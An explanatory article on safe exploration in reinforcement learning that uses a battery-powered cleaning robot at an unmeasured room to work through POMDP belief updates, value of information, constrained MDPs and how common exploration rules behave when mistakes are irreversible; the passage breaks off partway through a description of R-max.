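# Learning by trial and error when the agent does not know whether an action is safe

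## The problem of the unmeasured room

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, by letting it act and adjusting its behaviour according to the reward that follows. The agent finds out what its actions do by taking them, and some actions do damage. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can keep the harm it does below a stated limit while it is still learning, as well as afterwards. This is harder when the agent cannot tell whether an action is safe because that depends on a quantity it has not observed. For example, a battery-powered cleaning robot may be at the door of a room whose size it does not know. It can clean a small room and drive back to its charger, but in a large room its battery may die before it gets out.

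### The basic vocabulary

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and everything else is its environment. In their textbook *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto usually count even a robot's own motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. By the same rule, the cleaning robot's battery is also part of the environment.

An action is one of the choices open to the agent at a given moment, such as entering the room, cleaning the hall, or driving back to the charger. A policy is a rule that says which action to take given what the agent has observed. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number, and the agent tries to maximize the total reward over the long run rather than the next reward. Training changes the policy, so when low reward follows an action, the agent may learn to choose a different one in that situation.

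The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can observe it. An unknown state is a part of the state that the agent has not observed, such as the area of a room it has not entered. Many treatments assume that the agent observes the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world, the observation the agent receives and the internal state the agent keeps and updates, but notes that authors often make this assumption, which lets one symbol stand for all three. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses the term differently, calling a state unknown when the whole situation is too far from anything in the agent's memory.

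Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from it, rather than only for its expected reward. To collect reward, an agent must prefer actions that have worked before, but to find such actions it has to try ones it has never chosen. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that does only one or the other fails at its task. Where results vary by chance, the agent must also try each action many times to estimate its expected reward reliably.

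The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model that combines these pieces. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, that the distribution of future states depends only on the current state.

One of Sutton and Barto's worked examples is close to the cleaning robot. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching on a low charge leaves the battery low with probability β and drains it with probability 1 − β. Each can earns 1 point. If the battery runs out, the robot scores −3 and is rescued and fully recharged. The robot's own gauge shows everything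 that affects the next step. Elsewhere in the book, a robot decides whether to enter a new room in search of trash or return to its charger based on its charge and how easily it has found the charger before, not on the size of the room.

### The robot, the room and two versions of the job

The cleaning robot starts with 100 units of charge. It needs 10 to reach the door and 10 to return from the door to its charger, and it uses 1 per square metre of floor, so it can clean 80 square metres and still get back. The room measures 20, 50 or 120 square metres, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The robot earns 1 point per square metre if it finishes the room and loses 200 points if it runs out of power inside. It can instead clean the hall, which it knows, for 10 points.

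| Area of the room | Probability | Charge for the whole trip | Result if the robot cleans to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m² | 0.5 | 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 | Earns 20 |
| 50 m² | 0.3 | 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 | Earns 50 |
| 120 m² | 0.2 | 10 + 120 + 10 = 140 | Runs out inside, loses 200 |

The average area, weighted by the probabilities, is 49 square metres, well within the limit of 80. A designer who planned for the average room would see no danger, although one room in five strands the robot. Entering is worth it only if the expected score, including the chance of losing 200 points, is higher than the guaranteed 10 points from the hall.

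How dangerous it is not to know the room's area depends on whether the robot can stop partway through the job. If it can, it doesn't need to know the area to stay safe. It watches its gauge, cleans until 10 units remain and then drives back. In the largest room, this leaves 40 square metres dirty, and the owner may pay less for the job, or nothing.

Now suppose that the robot must finish once it has started, perhaps because it is laying a floor coating that spoils unless the whole coat goes down at once. In the largest room, it arrives at the door with 90 units, passes the point of no return after 80 square metres and stops after 90, with 30 left to cover. The gauge doesn't help, because the robot has no choice left by the time the gauge reads low. Starting the job was an irreversible action, meaning that nothing the agent does afterwards can get it back to where it was.

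Not knowing the room's area is dangerous by itself only when the robot must finish the job. If the robot can stop partway, the job is safe as long as the gauge is accurate and the trip back really uses 10 units, because the robot must know how much the trip back will use to turn around in time.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The room's area already has a definite value when the robot stands at the door, but the robot cannot see it. From there, a room of 20 square metres and one of 120 may give the same sensor reading. This is usually modelled as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of what it does not know. The robot's belief about the area starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it then detects an echo that a 20-square-metre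 room could not produce and that the two larger rooms produce equally often, the belief becomes 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the probability of the fatal room doubles. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a POMDP is itself an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for a belief is the average of the rewards in the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

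The rate at which carpet drains the battery is a rule of the world, and the robot can't learn it by looking through the door. It has to drive on carpet or get the figure from someone who has measured it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this kind of ignorance. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, the agent initially knows the possible states and actions but not the transition probabilities or rewards. If carpet takes 2 units per square metre instead of 1, the 50-square-metre room needs 120 units for the whole trip and becomes a trap too. For the robot that must finish, the chance of getting stranded rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the room is the same.

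An agent can treat unknown transition probabilities much as it treats a hidden state. It starts with a prior distribution over them and updates it with experience. This model is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and adding the unknown probabilities to the state turns it into a POMDP. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also covers a robot that cannot observe its state directly and does not know the transition or observation probabilities. Each "hyper-state" in that model combines the physical state with two sets of parameters, which act as running counts of state transitions and sensor observations. The reward depends only on the physical state and the action, so learning increases reward only by improving later choices.

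Room area and drain rate are mathematically similar unknowns, but knowledge of the drain rate stays useful for longer. A drain rate for carpet applies in every room with the same carpet, so a designer can justify using some charge, or some supervised trials, to learn it once. The area of one room is of little use in the next, so the agent has to measure each new room.

Neither model can represent a danger that nobody has listed. Suppose there is a staircase going down behind the door. A belief spread over three flat rooms gives the staircase a probability of zero, and updating on observations can never raise it. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) object in *MDPs with Unawareness* that traditional MDPs assume the decision maker knows all the states and actions. In their model, she knows that some actions are missing from her list, and an "explore" action may uncover one, with a probability that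 depends on how many remain and how long she has searched. They prove that if this probability is too low, she can never learn to act near-optimally. If it is a little higher, she can learn to do so, but it may take exponential time. If it is high enough, she can learn in polynomial time.

Halpern and colleagues consider missing states a smaller problem than missing actions. They argue that an agent that lands in a new state can use standard techniques to decide what to do next, provided it knows which actions are possible. This is reasonable for their goal of a high average reward in the long run, but it does not carry over to safety, because a robot that discovers the staircase by falling down it may be unable to act afterwards.

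### Where the problem got its name

Researchers described the danger well before "safe exploration" became a standard term. In 1993 Singh, Barto and colleagues warned that exploration might have unsafe or even catastrophic results. They argued that a system that learns while operating should maintain at least a minimum level of performance, especially if it involves expensive hardware. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) set out to "define and address the problem of safe exploration" in their Siemens paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They were concerned with states and transitions that can lead to damage.

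The problem became part of AI safety research when Amodei, Olah and colleagues included it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They did not claim it was new, and called it arguably the most studied of the five. Their example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot tries different ways of mopping as part of learning the job, but it must never try pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

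Amodei and colleagues distinguish this kind of accident from those caused by a badly written reward. The designer may have specified the right objective, and the agent would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but it has to choose with too little data. The unmeasured room is an example. The 200-point penalty for a stranded robot is appropriate, and a robot that knew the area would never start the largest room if it had to finish it.

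Designers can often avoid the problem with a hard-coded rule. For example, a robot helicopter can have a built-in routine that makes it climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but they doubt that it would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Rules can miss dangers even for the office robot. Once somebody has thought of the outlet, a short rule keeps the mop away from it. But in a variant from Sodhani's *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2018), the robot damages the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain, which a rule about outlets would not prevent.

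What Amodei and colleagues want instead is an agent that predicts which actions are dangerous from modest knowledge. Somebody who wishes to learn about tigers can buy a book about tigers rather than a tiger, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. They sketch several routes to this:

- Training can aim at good worst-case results, or at a small probability of very bad ones, instead of a good average.
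- Expert demonstrations can replace some of the exploration, and simulation can take over more of it.
- The agent can roam freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm.
- A trusted policy can set the limit, so that the agent takes only those risks from which that policy could recover.
- The agent can check with a person, though it may need answers too often or too fast for people to keep up.

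They also called for a suite of toy environments with conceptually distinct traps, so that an agent could not pass by memorising one of them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a suite of this general type. Its statement of the problem, that the agent should respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation, is the most useful one for a tester. A safety constraint is a limit on harm that the agent must respect whatever reward it could gain by breaking it, and each breach is a violation. For the cleaning robot, the constraint could be never to run out of power inside a room. This is stricter than the 200-point penalty, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

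### Failures in a simulator and failures in a building

Amodei and colleagues observe that an exploratory move in an Atari game can do only limited harm, because the agent loses some score or takes some damage. In the real world, a bad move may destroy the agent or trap it. Much of the difference is that a game can be reset. Sutton and Barto describe a task in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright, and the pole goes back to vertical after every fall. When a task is divided into episodes like this, the way each episode begins does not depend on how the last one ended. A simulator can provide that fresh start with almost no effort, as often as the learner needs it. In a real building, somebody has to find the robot and carry it out, and any short circuit or scratched floor remains.

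A rescue loses the can-collecting robot 3 points but returns it to full charge, which is a mild version of the reset. A model is ergodic if every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can eventually undo any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the guarantees behind existing exploration methods tend to rely on ergodicity. They argue that most physical systems are not ergodic, because the systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

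An agent without prior knowledge learns from its failures, so it matters that they do little harm. García and Fernández argue that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. In a simulator, such a visit is just another data point. If the cleaning robot had to get stranded 20 times in a real building before it learned to avoid it, it would lose 4,000 points, as much as it earns from finishing 80 rooms of 50 square metres. For some equipment, even one failure is too many. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) consider data-centre cooling units and robots whose critical constraints the agent must never break.

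Letting an agent make all its mistakes in simulation suits a game such as Go, where the rules are perfectly known and the program AlphaGo could train by playing against itself. Applying the same method to robotics can require a range of complex measures, such as simulated data or instruments installed in the surroundings, according to a Robohub article by the developers of ReLMM, a system that learns to clean up a room with a real robot while doing the job. A simulator also contains only the rooms, carpets and hazards that its builders put there. A robot that has practised on thousands of simulated doors with unknown rooms behind them still has no measurement of the next real room.

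## Deciding whether to enter, look first or stay out

At the door of an unmeasured room, the robot can enter, clean the hall instead, or find out more before it chooses. Once the designer has assigned a probability to each possible room size, the robot can compare the options' expected scores. Here, the robot must finish the job once it has started.

### What it is worth to know the area

If the robot enters without looking first, the two smaller rooms contribute 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 points to its expected score. The large room subtracts 0.2 × 200 = 40, which leaves −15. The hall gives a guaranteed 10 points, so the robot should stay out.

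Now suppose the robot gets a floor plan before it chooses. It enters if the room measures 20 or 50 square metres and cleans the hall if the room measures 120. Its expected score is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 27 points. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns a fact before choosing, which here is 27 − 10 = 17 points. The robot should give up at most 17 points for the floor plan. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) similarly splits the value of an optimal policy into what the agent could expect without having learnt anything (10 points here) and what the information adds (17).

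Information has value only if it can change the robot's choice. A sensor that could tell a 20-square-metre room from a 50-square-metre one, but could not detect the large room, would be worth nothing, because either of the smaller rooms gives more reward than the hall. The designer needs only a sensor that can tell the large room from the others.

The answer also depends on the size of the loss. If the robot loses L points when it runs out of power, entering blind is worth 25 − 0.2L, which is more than 10 only when L is below 75. At a loss of 200, entering blind is worth −15, so the robot should not do it. But an owner who could easily fetch the robot might set L at 60, which raises the value to 13, and then the robot should go in.

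### Looking with an imperfect sensor

Real sensors make mistakes. Suppose the robot has a sensor at the door that is right 90% of the time about whether the room is the large one. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each size by the chance of the reading in a room of that size, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For a reading of "not large", the total is 0.74.

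| Area of the room | Belief before | Chance of reading "not large" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.608 |
| 50 m² | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.365 |
| 120 m² | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.027 |

The reading cuts the risk from 20% to 2.7%, so entering is now worth 25 points, even with the loss at 200. A reading of "large", which comes up 26% of the time, raises the risk to 69% and makes entering worth about −129 points, so the robot cleans the hall instead. Reading before deciding is therefore worth 0.74 × 25 + 0.26 × 10 = 21.1 points, before subtracting the penalty for looking. That is 11.1 points more than staying out, so the robot should look if the penalty is less than 11.1 points.

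Looking may also use charge. The 50-square-metre room needs 70 of the robot's 100 units, so a scan that uses more than 30 units would make that room a trap too.

A second reading is worth less than the first. If the robot has read "not large" once and the sensor's errors are independent, another look adds about 3 points, because it sometimes catches a mistake in the first reading. Two "not large" readings lower the risk to 0.3%. But errors often have a lasting cause, such as a mirror or a curtain. The sensor will then repeat the mistake, and the robot will become more confident without having learnt anything.

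### The general model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the general form of this calculation, the partially observable MDP. A software page on R-universe, a repository for the R programming language, credits Karl Johan Åström with the underlying framework in 1965 and Kaelbling and colleagues with adapting it to artificial intelligence. The model adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a set of possible observations, and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. With T for the transition probabilities and b for the belief, the update is:

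b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O weights each probability by how well that state fits the observation, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. Looking through a door doesn't change the size of the room, so the sum equals the robot's old belief, and the formula reduces to the calculation in the table above.

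Kaelbling and colleagues considered letting the agent keep only the most probable state, but rejected this because the agent must account for how uncertain it is. For example, the most probable room measures 20 square metres, and a robot that acted as if it were in that room would enter without looking first.

The model also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. In one of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot discovers it is in a dead end by crashing. Entering the unmeasured room is also a measurement, and a perfectly accurate one, but the must-finish robot gets the result too late to use it.

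Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example is close to the robot's problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door is worth −45 points on average. After the agent listens once, opening the better door is still worth −6.5 on average. If the game goes on indefinitely and the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. When they reduced the accuracy of listening to 65%, the agent needed a difference of five.

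A mistake does less lasting harm in the tiger problem than in the cleaning robot's room. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door, so the agent can continue even if the tiger mauled it. The robot's battery, once empty, stays empty until somebody comes. A designer who uses the tiger problem's calculation for the robot therefore has to make the loss large enough to include the value of everything the robot can no longer do.

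### When the unknown is a rule

An unknown rule, such as the drain rate of carpet, calls for the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which *Reinforcement Learning* traces to Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002). With s for the ordinary state and b for the belief about the rules, the best achievable value satisfies:

V*(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V*(s′, b′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and b′ is the agent's belief after it sees where its action led. The probability P(s′ | s, b, a) is an average over the rules the agent considers possible, weighted by its belief in each.

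Suppose the robot knows that a room measures 50 square metres, and that its carpet uses either 1 unit per square metre or, with probability 0.3, 2 units. At 2 units, the room is a trap. Entering without a test is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −25 points. But the robot can first clean 5 square metres of the same carpet in the hall. Its gauge will fall by 5 units with probability 0.7 or by 10 with probability 0.3, and either result shows which rate applies. Testing the carpet before deciding is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 points, which is 28 more than the 10 points for the hall. Cleaning the strip earns no points, so all its value comes from the b′ in the equation. The result is worth another 28 points in the next such room with that carpet.

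The exact calculation is difficult because the number of possible beliefs grows with every step the agent might take. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, already described it as intractable. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, approximate it by simulation. In each simulation, their planner plays out a future under rules drawn from the agent's current belief and records the score. To save computation, it draws only the rules needed for that future. They prove that the result approaches the best policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. On a standard maze problem, their planner scored 965 on average, against 671 for the best of the three other methods they also ran.

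A finite number of simulations may be too few to include a rare danger. Guez and colleagues ran their planner with between 10 and 10,000 simulations. Suppose the cleaning robot planned with 10 and entered the room in all of them. If the large room had a probability of 20%, it would not appear in any of the 10 simulations in about 11% of the robot's decisions. If the probability were 2%, this would happen in about 82% of decisions. A simulation in which the robot tries the hall instead gives no information about the danger. A designer who plans by sampling should therefore make sure that the fatal cases are simulated, for example by including them deliberately and weighting the results by their true probability.

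Most reinforcement learning systems do not make this calculation. *BAMDP Shaping* notes that commonly used algorithms do not inherently account for the value of information, so designers often add a novelty bonus to compensate. This does not establish how agents with such a bonus behave when a mistake could be permanent.

### Four ways to state the safety requirement

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual aim in this framework as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards under the prior, the belief the agent starts with. That aim does not limit how often the robot may run out of power. With a loss of 60 points, entering without looking first is worth 25 − 0.2 × 60 = 13, against 10 for the hall, so the robot goes in, although one room in five will strand it. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable has to state the restriction explicitly.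 Wachi, Shen and Sui compare seven forms of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For the decision at the door, the differences that matter are between a penalty and three kinds of limit.

**A penalty in the reward**, such as the 200 or 60 points above, is simple, but the designer has to decide how much work makes up for a given amount of damage, and may get this wrong. *Tuning online algorithms for autonomous agents*, a student project by Seritan, simulated a Roomba that had a map of a room but did not know its own position. It had to find the exit without falling down the stairs. It lost 10 points for a fall, 1 for each bump against a wall and 0.1 for each time step. One run found the exit after 203 steps and scored −2.94. Another, from the same spot but facing a different way, fell down the stairs after 88 steps and scored −2.52, which was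 the better result by the measure the planner was maximising. Seritan raised the reward for reaching the exit from 10 to 100, but the robot still fell in 30% of runs, down from 34%. This was partly because the robot could sense only bumps, but the project shows that an average score can hide the one outcome the owner cares about.

**A limit on expected cost.** A constrained MDP (CMDP) counts damage separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's task as maximising expected reward subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected total cost of policy π and d is the limit. If each stranding counts as a cost of 1 and d is 0.05, the robot is not allowed to always enter blind, because the expected cost of that policy would be 0.2.

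The robot may, however, enter at random one time in four. Its expected cost is then exactly 0.05 and its expected score rises to 10.75, slightly better than the hall. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random in this way. The average cost stays within the limit, but the robot still runs a 20% risk each time it enters.

A common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let an algorithm find its size. The penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, and Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the "price" of violating the constraint. For the robot, the penalty is 15 points, which added to the loss of 60 gives the break-even figure of 75. The algorithm raises the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is well within the limit, so it may have to strand the robot repeatedly to find the right size.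 In Wachi and colleagues' table of methods, well-known algorithms of this kind have no theoretical guarantee of safety during training or even after it, which is a serious shortcoming for safe exploration.

A **chance constraint** requires that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit, such as 5%. In a single job the robot can run out of power only once, so this probability equals the expected number of strandings, and the robot that enters at random passes here too. To rule out random entry, the designer has to apply the limit at each entry, using the robot's belief at that moment. Entering without looking then fails whatever the reward, because the risk is 20%. Entering after a reading of "not large" passes, because the risk is 2.7%.

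The expected number of strandings and the probability of at least one differ over a longer period. Suppose the robot reads the sensor once at each of ten unrelated rooms, and staff rescue it whenever it is stranded. It strands itself in 2% of rooms, so the expected number of strandings is 0.2 and the probability of at least one is about 18%. Wachi and colleagues describe how designers use the fact that this probability never exceeds the expected number. If they hold the expected number to 0.05, the probability is at most 5%. For ten rooms, this allows 0.005 strandings per room. One reading per room is not enough to meet that limit, but a robot that enters only after two independent readings of "not large" has a risk of 0.002 per room, which is well within it.

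The strictest form of the constraint allows **no violation at all**, so it must hold at every step with probability 1. The robot may then enter only if the probability it assigns to the room being large is exactly zero, and no number of readings from a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time can bring it to zero. A sensor that never reported "not large" for a large room would be far more useful, even if it still mistook one smaller room in ten for a large one. With that sensor, "read, then decide" would be worth 25.3 points with no strandings. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often rely on an external mechanism for hard limits of this kind, such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

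With the loss set at 60, the requirements lead to different behaviour at the same door:

| Requirement | Enter with no reading? | Enter after one "not large"? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 in the reward | Yes, 13 against 10 | Yes, 28.8 against 10 |
| At most 0.05 expected strandings per job | At random, one time in four | Yes |
| At most 5% risk at each entry | No, the risk is 20% | Yes, the risk is 2.7% |
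| No violation | No | No |

For an irreversible action, the limit at each entry is the easiest of these to defend. Unlike an average, it doesn't let safe decisions offset reckless ones, and the agent can still use an imperfect sensor. The penalty is then well suited to choosing among the options that the limit allows.

### When the prior is wrong

All of these calculations take the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as given. Kaelbling and colleagues state that their method assumes "a complete and correct model". They also note that an agent in their model seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They argue that because the belief comes from a correct model, the reward the agent expects is the reward it will get on average. If the model is wrong, this argument fails, and the agent may pursue a reward that does not exist.

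Suppose the designer gives the large room a probability of 2% and keeps the other two in the same proportion. Before the cost of looking, and with the loss at 200 again, the options compare as follows:

| Prior probability of the large room | Enter blind | Read, then decide | Clean the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.6 | 28.3 | 10 |
| 20% | −15 | 21.1 | 10 |
| 60% | −107.5 | 5.1 | 10 |

If the robot believes that 2% of rooms are large, entering without looking is much better than staying in the hall. Looking first adds only 1.7 points, so the robot won't look if doing so loses it 2 points. If 20% of the rooms are in fact large, it will strand itself about ten times in 50 rooms, rather than once as it expected. A 5% limit on the risk of getting stranded at each entry would not stop it, because it would estimate the risk from the same wrong belief.

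A robot whose prior is too pessimistic loses fewer points than one whose prior is too optimistic. If it starts at 60%, it cleans the hall every time and earns 10 points instead of 21.1. But this mistake can last forever, because a robot that never enters or looks never collects the evidence that would correct it. An optimistic robot collects that evidence each time it gets stranded.

A designer who is unsure of the prior can work out how much it could change before the best plan changes. If looking is free, "read, then decide" is the best of the three plans for any probability of a large room between about 1% and 48%. The decision to look is therefore much less sensitive to the prior than the decision to enter, and a designer can justify the sensor knowing only that large rooms are neither very rare nor very common.

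A size that is not on the list is harder to guard against. Suppose the room measures 90 square metres. The trip needs 110 units, so the robot will run out, but its belief covers only rooms of 20, 50 and 120 square metres. As with the unlisted staircase, no reading can raise the probability of the missing size above zero. If the sensor gives "not large" for half of such rooms, the robot will calculate a risk of 2.7% half the time and enter a room where it is certain to be stranded. Researchers use the term realizability for the assumption that the truth is on the list. Guez and colleagues claim only that the policy is best with respect to the agent's prior belief, so their result offers no protection when the prior leaves out the truth.

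One partial remedy is to add an entry for "anything else" to the robot's list of possibilities and treat it as fatal. If the designer gives this entry a probability of 5%, reduces the others to make room, and assumes that the sensor reads "not large" half the time when the entry is true, the risk of entering after one such reading is 6.0% instead of 2.7%. Entering is still worth 17 points, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes in, but a robot with a 5% limit on risk now stays out until it has looked again. The 5% probability is a guess, but the extra entry prevents the robot from becoming certain that it is safe merely because its list was incomplete.

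### Whether an agent must try a dangerous action to learn that it is bad

If a good belief can keep the robot out of a fatal room, does an agent ever have to learn about disasters from experience? Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argued over this question with a critic in an online forum. She wanted conditions under which a learning agent can be shown to do well in an unknown environment. The obstacle is traps, which are roughly actions that permanently lose long-term value. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* lists traps and realizability among the background concepts of her work.

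The critic objected that nobody can learn about the worst dangers by trial and error. A civilisation that explored thoroughly would have to start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. The critic argued that an agent able to reason should use reasoning to decide what to do.

Kosoy replied that learning algorithms are already more than trial and error. She gave the example of posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one possible environment from its current belief and acts in the way that would be best in that environment. The agent doesn't need to try an action that its belief already rules out as bad. She wanted to describe the kind of world in which an agent can always learn enough about a trap before reaching it. For example, people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea, so they can keep exploring without starting one.

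The critic accepted this for an agent that is certain, but asked about one that assigns a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good. Posterior sampling would draw that hypothesis 5% of the time and act on it, which the critic said is still trial and error "in an important relevant sense". Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the dangerous hypothesis first, based on how it performs under its initial policy. She thought this could perhaps be formalised, but had no proof.

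The critic has the stronger argument here. Outside the unmeasured room, a robot using posterior sampling would sample one of the smaller possible rooms from its belief 80% of the time and go in. A robot that averages over its whole belief would stay out, because the expected score of entering is −15. Both robots start with the same belief, so besides a good belief, a robot needs a decision rule that gives the fatal case its full weight.

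Kosoy's strongest argument is about where good beliefs come from. She imagined two buttons, one leading to heaven and one to hell, with a deadline for choosing and no way to check which is which. No learning algorithm can do well in both versions of that world, so a theory can guarantee good results only if it excludes at least one of them by assumption. The critic would exclude neither, give up the guarantee of eventually performing well everywhere, and simply maximise expected utility under a fixed prior. Kosoy objected that such agents can do very badly in particular worlds. If an agent thinks lifting its left arm may send it to hell, it will never lift the arm, and so will never find out that it was wrong. She suspected that some optimism is part of rationality, and pointed out that early experimenters with electricity did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the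 world.

The cleaning robot is better off than the person at the two buttons because it can gather evidence from the hall with its sensor. With a reasonable prior, it can learn that large rooms are dangerous without ever running out of power. Without the sensor or another safe source of evidence, it would have to rely on its prior alone, and the 0.2 someone chose for it would determine whether it entered.

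## How ordinary exploration rules behave when mistakes are permanent

Most reinforcement learning agents use a simple rule to try unfamiliar actions often enough to learn. Some occasionally act at random. Others treat anything unfamiliar as if it were excellent, or draw a guess from their beliefs and act as if it were true. These rules work well when the agent can start again after a mistake. But when the robot is at the door of the room it must finish, any of these rules can strand it.

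### Acting at random

Under the simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks one of its actions at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose the robot comes to the same door every day and can enter, clean the hall, wait, scan the doorway or drive back to its charger. Its estimates favor cleaning the hall, and ε is 0.1, so it enters with probability 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02 on each visit. If the room behind the door is the large one, the probability that the robot stays out for 50 visits is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance of disaster is 64%. The risk would be the same if the robot's estimates already showed that the room was fatal, because the random choice does not depend on them.

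If the robot visits a different room each time and one room in five is large, the chance of disaster over 50 visits falls to 18%, provided the robot keeps preferring the hall. It may stop preferring the hall, because four in five random entries end well and earn 20 or 50 points, more than the hall gives. A robot that keeps a single estimate for "entering rooms" would start entering them on purpose after one entry that ended well.

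Designers often reduce ε as training goes on. If ε is 1/t on visit t, the chance of disaster at the large room is still 61% after 50 visits and reaches 95% after a million. If ε is 1/t², the robot has a 70% chance of never entering, but it makes only a limited number of random choices under this schedule. Sutton and Barto explain that any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in general must keep updating its estimate for every action in every state. To have that guarantee, an agent that learns only from its own experience must keep taking every action, including the fatal one.

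### Walking beside a cliff

A small task in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how random exploration interacts with what an agent learns. An agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along one edge. Each step scores −1. Stepping off the cliff scores −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

They compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, they adjust the estimate by a fraction α of its error:

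Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

A Q-learning agent values the next state by the best action available there, whereas a SARSA agent uses the action it takes next, which is sometimes random.

With ε set to 0.1 for both methods, Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, and the agent sometimes falls off because of its random steps. If the path passes ten squares beside the cliff, and one of the four directions at each square leads over it, the agent falls on about 22% of crossings. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. If the designer gradually reduced ε, both methods would eventually learn the path along the edge.

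The same difference appears at the door of a room that the robot has already found to be fatal. Suppose the hall is worth 10 points, entering the room loses 200 and the other three actions earn nothing. Q-learning gives standing at the door a value of 10, the value of the best action there. SARSA also counts the robot's random choices, so its value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 200) ÷ 5 = 5.2. If another route to the hall avoided the door and was worth 8 points, only the SARSA robot would take it.

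SARSA is therefore the better choice of the two for an agent that must explore near a known danger. It doesn't help with an unknown danger, because both agents learned about the cliff by falling off it many times. Each fall subtracts 100 points and returns the agent to the start, which makes the task ergodic. If the first fall had ended training, neither agent would have learned a path.

### Assuming the best

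An optimistic agent assumes that whatever it has not tried is as good as it could possibly be. Researchers had long used this as a rule of thumb when Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a formal justification for it. Their algorithm needs to know the largest possible reward, Rmax, in advance. It then works as follows:

1. The agent builds a model in which every untried action pays Rmax and leads to an imaginary state where every action pays Rmax forever.
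2. It computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it.
3. When it takes an action in a state for the first time, it records the real reward. It also counts which states follow.
4. Once it has taken the action there often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

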